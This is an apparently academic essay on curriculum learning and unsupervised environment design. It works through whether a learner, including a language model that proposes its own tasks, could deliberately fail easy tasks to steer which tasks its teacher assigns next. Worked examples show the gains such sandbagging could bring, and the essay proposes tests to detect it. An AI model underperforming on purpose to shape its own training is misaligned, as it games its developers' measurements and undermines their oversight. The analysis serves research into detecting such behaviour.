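Employers who raise targets after good results face a similar problem. A worker who beats this month's quota may get a higher one next month, so they have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Suppose a worker earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above the target, and next month's target is set at this month's output. An extra unit earns the worker 1 now but reduces next month's bonus by 1, so it is worth 1 − δ. A worker who ignores the future (δ = 0) has the full incentive to produce it, while a worker with δ = 0.9 has only a tenth of that incentive. Patience made Zhang and Parkes's agent more cooperative, but it makes this worker less so, because the employer responds to good results by asking for more and never threatens to end the arrangement. A teacher that replaces mastered levels with harder ones responds in the same way.

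How much a follower can gain also depends on the leader's patience. Chen and colleagues describe work by Haghtalab and others (2022) in which a leader that does not discount the future can get truthful responses from a follower that does. The model in Chen and colleagues' paper is closer to the opposite case, with a patient follower and a leader that always acts on the latest report. A replay teacher that ranks levels by their most recent scores also acts on the latest report, so it would have little protection from a patient student.

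What a student could gain also depends on the game. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) studies leaders that start without information and face fully informed, strategic followers. Such a leader can learn its best strategy in most games, but not all.

### A student rewarded for low regret

One version of UED gives a student that plans ahead no reason to mislead the teacher. The teacher knows exact regret and always picks the level where it is highest, and the student's reward is minus its regret on that level. A student with policy π that anticipates the teacher's choice expects a reward of

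−max_θ Regret(π, θ)

To maximise this, it must solve

min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

which is the minimax regret problem that UED sets out to solve. If the student deliberately fails a level, its regret there rises. Either the teacher's choice and the student's reward stay the same, or the teacher picks that level and the reward falls.

The result of Birmpas and colleagues leads to the same conclusion from the teacher's side. The leader gets at least M no matter how the follower lies. Here the student's reward is minus the teacher's payoff, so no lie can bring the student more than −M, which an honest student already gets.

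Foresight can help even when no policy does well in every level. Suppose two mazes look alike at the first junction, but turning left earns 1 in the first maze and turning right earns 0.5 in the second. Wrong turns earn nothing. If the student turns left with probability x, its regret is 1 − x in the first maze and 0.5x in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 2/3, where both are 1/3. A student that reacts only to the current levels may overshoot this value. While it gets the first maze, it learns to turn left more often, until its regret is higher in the second maze and the teacher switches to that maze. A student that anticipates the switch can move to x = 2/3 without overshooting.

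The minimax regret guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which training may not reach. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that, in adversarial training, updating both players at the same rate can lead to a different solution than letting one finish adapting before each update of the other.

### A student rewarded for return

In most UED systems the student maximises ordinary return, as Mitsides and colleagues note. Its reward is therefore no longer the opposite of the teacher's score. Suppose the student can master two levels, the first worth a return of 1 and the second worth 0.2, and the teacher still scores levels by exact regret. If the student plays both perfectly, its regret is 0 on each, so the two levels score the same. If the teacher draws them evenly, the student averages 0.6. If the student instead fails the first level 5 per cent of the time, its regret there is 0.05,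 so the teacher always chooses that level and the student averages 0.95.

If the teacher measured regret exactly, one failure in a million would be enough, and the student's return could be arbitrarily close to 1. If the teacher estimates regret from a few episodes, the student has to fail more often. Suppose the teacher runs 20 test episodes on each level before every choice. A student that fails 5 per cent of the time will then show no failures on the first level in 36 per cent of the tests, and its average return drops to about 0.82. The best failure rate in this case is about 10 per cent, which gives an average return of 0.86.

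The developer loses little in this example. The first level comes up every time only if the student's regret is lower on every other level, so the student has to stay good at the second level to keep getting the first. The developer loses more when there is a level that the student has not mastered.

Suppose there is also a third level, worth 0.5, that the student can currently solve at most 40 per cent of the time. The student's best average return there is 0.2, so its regret is 0.3. A student that plays as well as it can gets only this level and earns 0.2. If it instead fails the first level 31 per cent of the time, its regret there is 0.31, so the teacher switches to that level and the student earns 0.69. Its largest regret has barely changed, but it now fails almost a third of its attempts at a level it could always solve, and it gets no practice on the level it most needs to learn.

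The student can get this without outwitting the teacher in every round. It commits to a fixed strategy and lets the teacher adapt, which makes the student the leader. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains why this works against no-regret learners, a large family of learners that do about as well over time as their best single action would have done. Regret in this sense is different from regret on a level. A no-regret learner converges to a best response against a player whose strategy never changes, so that player can get at least what a Stackelberg leader would.

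Some learners allow even larger gains. The same work calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can do better against it than any fixed commitment would allow, by a margin that does not shrink to zero over time. In the example with three levels, no fixed policy can earn more than 0.7 from the first level while keeping its regret above that of the hard level. But suppose the teacher measures regret in separate test episodes and then trains the student on the chosen level for a long time. A student that could recognise the tests would fail the first level only in those tests, play it perfectly in training and earn close to 1.

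*Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) proves a related result for UCB, a common algorithm that favours options with high average payoffs or few trials so far. In a certain class of games, a player can choose its moves to make the payoffs UCB observes misleading. Over time, that player gets a strictly higher payoff than the best fixed commitment would give it. The result would apply to a curriculum only if the teacher chose levels with UCB and the payoffs met the result's conditions.

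### What changes when the teacher only estimates regret

The case for a student rewarded for low regret requires the teacher to know its own payoff. In practice teachers use estimates, most of which depend on the student's own results. Let θ̂(π) be the level with the highest estimated regret when the student plays policy π. A student that plans ahead and wants low true regret now solves

min_π Regret(π, θ̂(π))

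The objective no longer includes the inner maximum over levels, so the student needs low regret only on the level that the regret estimate selects and can have high regret on all the others.

Positive value loss counts only better-than-expected results. With accurate value predictions, a level worth v that the student solves with probability p scores v × p(1 − p) on average, so a level the student always fails scores 0. On the earlier three levels, the student can stop solving the hard level and fail the first one 5 per cent of the time. Once the value function has adapted, the first level scores 0.0475 and the other two score 0.

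| Teacher's score | Student's behaviour | Level it gets | Return | Regret on that level | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | Plays its best | Hard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Exact regret | Fails first level 31% of the time | First | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Positive value loss | Plays its best | Hard | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Positive value loss | Always fails hard level, fails first 5% of the time | First | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

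Under exact regret, steering raises the student's return but slightly increases its regret, so only a student rewarded for return would steer. Under positive value loss, steering improves both, so a student rewarded for low regret would also gain from it. Meanwhile, the student's true regret on the hard level rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the teacher stops giving it that level.

It would be even worse to set the student's reward to the negative of estimated regret instead of the negative of true regret. If a student had never solved a level and its value function correctly predicted failure, its estimated regret would be 0 on every level, under either positive value loss or MaxMC. The student could therefore get the highest possible reward without ever reaching a goal.

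PAIRED closes part of this gap, because half of its estimate comes from the antagonist. If the protagonist gives up on the hard level while the antagonist still solves it at least once per round, estimated regret there rises from 0.3 to 0.5, which increases the generator's reward for building it. The protagonist could still earn 0.69 by failing the first level 31 per cent of the time. If the antagonist's reward is ordinary return, it has an even easier option, which is to fail the hard level itself. The estimate there would fall below zero, because the protagonist would be doing better than the antagonist. The generator would then earn more by building the two levels that both students can master. If it built them equally often, the antagonist's average return would rise from at most 0.2 to 0.6.

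## Has a learner been seen to distort its own curriculum?

Researchers have documented UED students whose weaknesses misdirected the teacher, but nothing in those cases suggests that a student failed on purpose. A brief literature search found no published test of whether a UED student can deliberately steer its curriculum, though it may have missed one. The evidence that selection can favour learners that influence their own training comes from simpler settings, such as Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

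Before UED, researchers working on coevolution already suspected that learners might hold back their own teaching. In coevolution, learners improve by competing with each other, so each is part of the others' training environment.

### Placating the teacher

*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes learning as a second game on top of the one being learned. In this second game, a teacher asks questions, a student responds, and each receives a payoff. The teacher wants to expose and correct the student's weaknesses, while the student wants "to placate the teacher and avoid further correction".

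Whether the student learns anything depends on the payoffs. A teacher that gains when the student does well may ask questions that are too easy, while one that gains when the student does badly may ask questions that are too hard. Learners of similar ability that teach each other should get questions of about the right difficulty, but they can also settle into what Pollack and Blair call a mediocre stable state, where neither improves. This state is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, so neither learner gains by changing its behaviour alone.

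They describe several ways the players could distort the curriculum. The players might keep to one style of play, which leaves the teacher little room to find a weakness. They might also play for draws or, where draws are impossible, take turns throwing games by making bad early moves so that the other wins easily.

Selection could produce this behaviour even among players that intend nothing. Blair and Pollack describe the mechanism in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, and call their own description anthropomorphic. Suppose the possible games fall into two regions, X and Y, and X contains the games that follow a certain opening. If most players choose that opening, variants that are good at X win more often, even if they are poor at Y. Once the surviving players are good at X, choosing the opening wins more games, so this choice spreads too. The two tendencies reinforce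 each other, and the players may never learn the rest of the game.

A second group of learners can weaken this loop, because choosing X becomes less rewarding as opponents get good at it. But if both groups choose X and specialise in it, they can create a larger loop in which they reinforce each other's habit of choosing X.

### The backgammon experiment

Pollack and Blair wanted to explain why self-play had worked so well in backgammon when it had often stalled in games such as chess and tic-tac-toe. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro trained a backgammon network by self-play, using temporal difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. A later version, TD-Gammon, reached world-class strength. Pollack and Blair suspected that much of the success came from the game itself, so they tried a far cruder learning method on it.

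The network evaluated positions using 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero. In each generation, the program added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger. The two then played pairs of games, and each pair used the same dice rolls with the order of play reversed. If the challenger won three games out of four, the champion's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's. The requirement rose to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000.

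After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Ten further runs, which tightened the requirement only when challengers were succeeding often enough, all produced competitive players.

In this set-up the champion is the student, the challenger is the teacher, and the 5 per cent shift is the correction. A champion that no challenger beats keeps its weights, whether it is a strong player or has found a way to avoid losing. Thrown games could protect it. If four games are independent and the players are evenly matched, the challenger has a 5/16 chance, or about 31 per cent, of winning at least three. But if each player always throws the game in which it moves first, each wins one game of every pair and the champion never changes.

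According to Pollack and Blair, dice make such arrangements hard to sustain. Random rolls lead to many kinds of position, so neither player can keep the game within a narrow range. Early mistakes are also unlikely to give the opponent a safe win. To measure how often the likely winner changes, they took positions from games that the final network played against itself and played each one out 200 times with different dice rolls. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent.

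If a thrown game in the calculation above gave the other player an 85 per cent chance of winning instead of a certain win, the challenger would win at least three of the four games about 21 per cent of the time. Throwing games would still protect the champion a little, but far less than it would without dice.

Thrown games also have a weakness unrelated to dice, because a challenger could accept its easy wins and then try to win when its turn came to lose. Without dice, it would win two games for certain and need only one of the other two, so it would succeed 75 per cent of the time against an equal opponent. The champion could not retaliate, because the network chooses its moves from the current position alone and has no memory of earlier games. Mutual draws are more stable, because a challenger that stops cooperating gains nothing if either side can force a draw.

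Pollack and Blair reported no collusion in their backgammon runs. They used collusion to explain failures in other games, but did not test that explanation by running the same algorithm on a game without dice. Their first attempt at backgammon faltered after reaching a win rate of about 33 per cent against PUBEVAL at 20,000 generations. They suspected that matches of only a few games allowed lucky challengers to win, which made the weights drift.

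They did show that an opponent that changes with the learner is useful. In a separate test, they trained players against a fixed opponent taken from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of the original run. All of these players ended up weaker than those trained by a version of the same algorithm that used the current champion as the opponent. The weak fixed opponent soon became too easy, and the strong one was too hard at first.

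Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, objected that the new players were much weaker than Pollack and Blair had suggested. Over 10,000 games, Tesauro's 1992 network with the same number of hidden units won 55.7 per cent against PUBEVAL, compared with 40 to 45 per cent for theirs. Tesauro estimated the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, the best score was 41 per cent. The weights were still very small when progress stopped, so the network was computing little more than a weighted sum of its inputs.

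Tesauro's reply weakens the argument from backgammon, although it does not discuss collusion. If the crude method stalled well below the level the network could reach, the dice had not removed every obstacle to learning. The reply also gives an ordinary explanation for a plateau that could otherwise be mistaken for a mediocre stable state.

### Where the idea of thrown games came from

For the thrown games, Pollack and Blair cite a 1994 paper by Peter Angeline on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version of that game, two players who always cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other. Angeline considered what happens when this isn't true, and called the resulting behaviour non-mutual cooperation.

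In an example from Neill's *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 7, and the cooperator earns 0. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, and mutual defection pays each 1. Two players who take turns defecting average 3.5, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Each accepts a payoff of 0 half the time because the other will do the same.

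The comparison with backgammon is therefore loose. In a game with one winner and one loser, two equal players each win half the time whether they throw games or play honestly. Throwing games cannot raise their average result, so it could help them only by preventing changes to their weights. Neill's strategies can also remember the previous round or two, which lets them coordinate their turns and punish a partner who takes too many.

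People could make such a bargain knowingly. Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, worried that if a software tutor adapts to its students' ratings, a student might reward it for avoiding difficult topics, and the tutor might learn to entertain instead of teach. They raised this as a design problem and had no data showing that it happened.

### A weak driver and simpler tracks

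In UED the evidence is more direct, because researchers can record both the student's results and the levels that follow. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines why PAIRED fails in car racing, where the generator builds a track by placing 12 control points. Early in training, the generator found tracks on which the protagonist did much worse than the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up. After 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million the protagonist still could not drive plain round tracks, although the antagonist, which had learned from the same tracks with the same algorithm, could.

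The tracks stayed simple because a round track that only the antagonist could drive already gave the generator a large reward. That reward normally disappears once the protagonist masters the easy levels. Here the protagonist was stuck, and because it kept failing, the generator kept producing tracks from which the protagonist learned nothing.

This is influence on a curriculum, and the antagonist benefited because it kept collecting high returns on easy tracks. But the protagonist's returns stayed low, and neither student's update gave it credit for the tracks that came next. Mediratta and colleagues attribute the failure to exploration, meaning that the protagonist did not happen to drive well often enough to learn how.

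Their attempted repairs partly support this. They had the students imitate each other and gave all three networks an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour. Together, these changes produced more complex tracks, and the protagonist did better than a student trained with PLR on held-out tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. However, the entropy bonus alone was enough to prevent the original collapse. Because the generator also received the bonus, the result does not show how much the protagonist contributed to the collapse.

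PAIRED also produced poor curricula in grid mazes, but the student probably didn't cause them. When the generator had 25 blocks to place, the two students earned almost the same returns in training, while the generator's choices quickly lost their variety. When it could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became sparser during training. Averaged over 12 test mazes and five training runs, the original PAIRED solved 24 per cent of attempts in the 25-block version. Having the protagonist imitate the antagonist gave 18 per cent, a difference within the noise. The entropy bonus raised the figure to 45 per cent, and combining the two raised it to 59 per cent. If a gap between the students had been the main problem, imitation alone should have helped more.

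A curriculum that gets easier while test results stay poor can have different causes. In the car-racing case, the generator was still rewarded for easy tracks because the protagonist was weak. In the mazes, the generator had stopped exploring.

The antagonist can mislead the generator too, as in Mead and colleagues' mazes with a key and a locked door. Mediratta and colleagues also replaced PAIRED's trained generator with ACCEL's random edits, but still scored levels by the gap between the two students. In both grid mazes and the two-legged walking task, this hybrid did worse than ordinary ACCEL, which scores levels by positive value loss. The gap between two imperfect students was apparently a worse guide to which levels were worth practising.

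### Regret that practice cannot reduce

Better estimates of regret would not prevent all such failures. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a teacher with exact regret can also get stuck, a problem they call regret stagnation. It arises when the student cannot tell two levels apart but the levels require different actions.

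In their first example, the teacher can choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones. A T-maze has its goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the student cannot see which. The reward is 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. If the student turns left with probability x, its regret is 2 − 2x when the goal is on the left and 2x when it is on the right. These add up to 2, so at least one is always 1 or more. The reward in an ordinary maze is between 0 and 0.9, so regret there cannot exceed 0.9.

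A teacher that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will therefore choose T-mazes forever, even though the student can learn nothing more from them. When Beukman and colleagues gave PLR exact regret scores, it soon trained the student almost entirely on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary mazes held back for testing.

The student's limitation determines the curriculum here, and the student can affect only which of the two T-mazes comes up. Whatever it does, its regret on ordinary mazes cannot exceed 0.9 and the larger of its regrets on the two T-mazes cannot fall below 1, so it cannot get more ordinary mazes by changing its behavior.

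A second experiment shows how little the minimax regret guarantee can help in such a case. The student must pull the correct one of 64 levers. In some levels it can see which lever is correct, and it earns 1 for pulling that lever and −1 for any other. In the rest, the answer is hidden and the payoffs are ten times as large. A student that guesses uniformly at random there earns about −9.7 on average, so its regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret cannot exceed 2.

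PLR trained its student almost entirely on levels that hid the answer, where no student can do better than one success in 64. The student then played roughly at random even on levels where the answer was visible. That policy still satisfies minimax regret, because the largest regret comes from the levels with hidden answers and cannot be reduced.

Beukman and colleagues built a method called ReMiDi to check that the student could have learned more. After some ordinary training, ReMiDi starts a new buffer that leaves out levels that look the same to the student as those in earlier buffers. The student keeps its behaviour on the old levels and learns on the new ones. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student guessed hidden answers as well as the ordinarily trained student did, and it always pulled the correct lever when it could see which one was correct.

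The same happened in simulated robotics, where the teacher could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required an action the robot had no way of knowing. The table gives the return on walking without disturbances, averaged over ten training runs.

| Simulated body | PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed all these environments to have regret that training cannot remove. They note that this stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because the usual scores measure regret imperfectly. Their experiments show that the failure can happen and how it works, but give little evidence of how common it is.

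### Why learning curves would not reveal deliberate steering

UED papers usually report the student's average return in training, the difficulty of the levels and the success rate on test levels. A student could fail some levels on purpose while all of these measures looked normal.

In the earlier example with three levels, the student more than tripled its average return by failing an easy level often enough to avoid the hard one. This would look like rapid progress on a training curve. If a test set included the hard level, the student's results on that level would plateau, as they would for any student that had reached its limit.

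The levels' difficulty is no better as evidence, because a protagonist that failed on tracks in order to keep them simple could have produced the same curves that Mediratta and colleagues recorded. The better reasons to reject that explanation, neither of which the curves can show, are that the protagonist gained no return from the simple tracks and that its training did not reward it for influencing them.

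Averages also hide selective failure. If a student deliberately fails one level in a hundred, its overall success rate falls by at most one percentage point, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. Success rates for each level would show the failures but not whether they were deliberate, because forgetting and poor exploration also cause failures on particular levels.

A convincing test would need to show that the student can solve the level and that it fails because of what the teacher does next. To test whether the student can solve the level, researchers could run it on the same level in episodes that don't affect the curriculum. A student that had forgotten the level would fail there too, as would one with a fixed habit of failing it. A little further training on that level alone might then show whether the student still had the skill.

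For the second, researchers could switch the teacher's score from learnability to MaxMC, so that if the student kept failing a level it had solved before, the teacher would bring the level back instead of removing it. A student that was failing in order to avoid the level would then have reason to start solving it. A student that lacked the skill would keep failing. So would a student that failed only out of a habit selected by an outer loop, at least until further selection removed the habit.

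Both tests assume that the student can tell when its results matter. Most UED students cannot, because they see neither the scores nor the teacher's rule and keep no memory from one level to the next. If such a student failed equally often under every condition, that would be evidence against it deliberately steering its curriculum, but would not show what a student with memory and knowledge of its training might do.

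## What changes when a language model helps to choose its own tasks?

Unlike most UED students, a language model may have learned about reinforcement learning from text before its own reinforcement learning begins, and some recent systems give it a report on how that training is going. It can write tasks as well as solve them, so developers can give it part of the teacher's job.

Some developers filter a fixed set of problems, keeping only those the model sometimes solves. Others train a proposer, which may be the same model, to write problems that suit the solver's ability. A newer approach lets the current model read a summary of its failures and choose the settings for its next round of training. In all these designs, the solver's answers affect which tasks follow, but training does not reward the answers for that effect. A model that writes tasks or settings can also change its curriculum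 through what it writes, without failing any problems.

### Dropping problems with uniform results

Many developers train language models on maths by sampling several answers to the same problem and comparing them. GRPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier, gives each answer in the group an advantage

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

where R_i is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

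*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, filters out these wasted problems with a method called dynamic sampling. The algorithm draws problems from a dataset, samples 16 answers to each, discards any problem whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing until the batch is full. Adding the filter raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 per cent. The filter was the last of several changes to basic GRPO, which had scored 30 per cent, so its gain might have been different had it been added earlier.

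If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n attempts all have the same result is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Dropped with 8 attempts | Dropped with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |

Even without the filter, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers receive the same reward. Replacing such problems with others makes the update larger and less noisy, but leaves each problem's expected share of it the same, apart from details such as how the algorithm averages over long and short answers. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for discarding most hard problems and concentrating training on those of medium difficulty, but most of the model's influence is present without the filter.

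A model's success rate on a problem can reduce or increase how much it trains on that problem. A model that always fails a problem gets no training on it. A problem that the model solves 99 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of passing a filter that requires both right and wrong answers among eight attempts. If the success rate slips to 90 per cent, that chance rises to 57 per cent. Rare successes also have a large effect on training. One right answer in eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer when four are right, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposes weighting rare successes even more heavily.

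Unlike a replay buffer, DAPO's filter has no memory. DAPO draws each batch from the same dataset, so a problem that it drops from one batch can return in a later one.

### Ranking questions by learnability

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as a UED level and ranks questions by learnability, p(1 − p). At every step, the algorithm draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and trains on the quarter with the highest scores. This changes the mix of questions. DAPO's filter would keep both a question the model gets right four times in eight and one it gets right seven times in eight, but LILO ranks the first higher because it scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.11.

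The table shows test accuracy with and without this selection. The last column shows how many times fewer training steps LILO needed to match the other method's best result. PPO and VinePPO are other reinforcement learning algorithms, and the datasets are collections of maths questions.

| Algorithm and dataset | Without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
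| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The time savings are smaller when sampling the extra answers is a large part of the work. With PPO, a training step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so training was only about twice as fast even though it needed 2.5 times fewer steps. VinePPO already samples hundreds of answers per question, and its time per step rose by 2.5 per cent.

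Foster and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the expected improvement from one update, which rises in proportion to learnability under certain assumptions. This explains why a model learns little from questions with almost no learnability, but it does not guarantee that the model will learn much from questions with high learnability. For example, a question about the result of a coin flip would always have maximum learnability, even though the model could never learn to predict the answer. When Foster and colleagues applied LILO to a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning, LILO found plenty of questions with high learnability, but the model barely improved.

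Learnable questions also become scarce. As training accuracy on GSM8K approached 95 per cent, the selection step had trouble filling its batches until Foster and colleagues doubled the number of candidates.

A model could raise a mastered question's ranking by sometimes answering it wrong, but LILO doesn't reward this because its update leaves out the curriculum term. In the smaller experiments, the attempts used to select questions also serve as training data, so training penalises the mistakes that made a question look learnable. Larger runs use separate attempts for selection and training, but the model sees the same question both times, so it has no obvious way to fail only during selection.

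### One model that writes and solves problems

A filter can only choose among problems that someone has supplied. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own, starting from a single trivial program. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden. One round works as follows:

1. In its role as proposer, the model sees some earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. For some tasks it instead takes an existing program and writes several inputs and a short message describing the program.
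2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. In its role as solver, the model predicts the output, finds an input that would produce it, or reconstructs the program from examples and the message.
4. Python checks the answers, and a single update to the shared weights uses the rewards from both roles.

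The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the reward is in fact highest when exactly one attempt succeeds. Very hard tasks are still a poor choice for the proposer, because often no attempt succeeds and the reward is 0. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

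(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight attempts, this peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26 per cent. It is 0.50 for a task the solver gets right half the time and 0.29 for one it gets right 5 per cent of the time.

The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The model's maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although every training task was about code. Bigger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion.

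Rewarding the proposer accounts for only a small part of the gain. The full method raised a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues still prompted the model to propose tasks but trained it only on its solutions, the average reached 45.4. They report one figure per variant, so some of the 1.4-point difference may be chance.

### What shared weights change

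Zhao and colleagues write the goal of training as a single sum, in which λ sets the weight of the solver's reward:

average of (r_propose + λ × r_solve)

Taken literally, this could reward deliberate underperformance. If the solver sometimes gets a task right, the sum averages about (1 − s) + λs. When λ is below 1, the sum rises as the solver gets worse, as long as it still succeeds occasionally. An optimiser that followed every effect of the weights on this sum would push the solver to fail more.

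The actual algorithm does not do this, because it calculates advantages separately for each role and type of task:

A = (r − average reward for that role and task type) / (standard deviation for that role and task type)

The proposer's reward changes only the probability of the text that proposed the task, and the solver's reward changes only the probability of the solver's answers. A wrong answer may raise the proposer's reward, but that reward does not reinforce the answer.

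The proposer and solver share the same weights, so an update to one also changes the other. Learning to write programs may help the model understand them, or the two skills may interfere. Zhao and colleagues suggest interference as a possible reason why training the proposer helped so little. Either effect can occur without the model aiming for a better curriculum.

Sharing weights may also make it easier for the proposer and solver to develop matching habits. Proposed programs often contained comments explaining what the code did. When Zhao and colleagues removed the comments to make the tasks harder, performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had carried hints from proposer to solver, which made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

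In principle, a comment could also mark a task as one to fail. If the solver had a habit of failing tasks with a certain mark, the proposer could get more reward by adding that mark to tasks that would otherwise be too easy. But training would penalise the solver for these failures, so the habit would tend to disappear. Zhao and colleagues did not report this.

### Separate copies and answers by majority vote

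*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also begins with one model, but makes two copies and trains them in turn. One copy, the challenger, writes maths questions while the weights of the other, the solver, stay fixed. The solver then trains while the challenger's weights stay fixed. Updating one copy therefore does not directly change the other's weights.

R-Zero has no program to check the answers. The solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If m is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger earns

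1 − 2 × |m − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. This reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. The updated challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one.

The solver's answers therefore decide both which questions it trains on and what it learns from them. A maze student can fail a level on purpose, but it can't move the goal. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but the solver answers 12 in six of ten attempts and 15 in the other four. The question passes the filter with 12 as its label, and training makes the solver less likely to answer 15. If the solver always gives the same answer, right or wrong, the question scores 0 and the filter removes it.

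After three rounds, the average maths score of a 4-billion-parameter model had risen from 42.58 to 49.07. It reached 45.01 when the questions came from an untrained challenger. The questions became harder over the rounds. A solver saved after the first round got 59 per cent of that round's questions right, but only 47 per cent of the third round's. Over the same period, the share of correct labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The average score fell to 46.52 in the fourth round, and smaller models peaked earlier.

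This decline is a case of harmful influence without steering. The solver's mistakes change its training, and worsening labels may be one reason for the decline, but nothing suggests that the solver made mistakes in order to change its training. Its reward depends only on whether each answer matches the label, not on how its answers affect the challenger in the next round.

The delay between rounds still matters. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero, alternates five challenger updates with ten solver updates. The solver's accuracy falls sharply whenever a new set of questions arrives, because the challenger has adapted to what the solver can now do. Each update still rewards the solver for mastering the current questions. But an outer loop that compared solvers by their training reward across several rounds could favour those that had kept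 the challenger's questions easy.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses the same weights to propose and solve problems, with majority votes for problems that are hard to check. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) uses one model with two prompts to compare rewards based on a program's real output with rewards based on the output the proposer claims. Rewards based on the claim give the proposer another way to influence its score. If the proposer claims a wrong output that the solver also produces a quarter of the time, an easy task can look hard but solvable.

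Huang and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with Absolute Zero, and it scored 46.42 in maths. That is below R-Zero's result, but it does not show that separate copies work better, because the two systems also differ in their tasks, rewards and ways of checking answers.

### Rewarding a task for what it teaches

Absolute Zero and R-Zero score a task by how the solver does on it before training, but a difficult task is not necessarily useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's score measures how confused the solver is, and is a poor indicator of whether the problem would improve the solver's use of tools.

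*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) gives the challenger extra reward when several versions of the solver disagree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the challenger a stored record to use when writing new questions, which provides another way for earlier results to affect later tasks.

*CompassPlay* (2026) changes the proposer's reward so that it depends on the direction in which a task moves the solver. In its coding experiments, the proposer and solver may share weights, in which case the model is rewarded for proposing tasks that change its own later behaviour in the intended direction. The solver is still rewarded for correct answers, so it gains nothing by failing.

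The same idea can apply to whole training runs. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model proposes ways to improve the development of language models. Testing each proposal would take a full training run, so a second model predicts the gains, and a few real runs keep its predictions accurate. The proposing model gets credit for effects that would appear only after later training, much further ahead than in Absolute Zero. The outcomes it learns to steer towards depend on which gains the developer measures and how well the second model predicts them.

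### A model that sets its own training environment

Language models first helped to choose tasks for other learners. In *EnvGen* (2024), a language model read a report on a small game-playing agent and wrote new environments for it. For example, when the agent was bad at collecting coal, the model wrote an environment that gave it more practice. The language model did not train in these environments, so its own skills did not depend on the curriculum it wrote.

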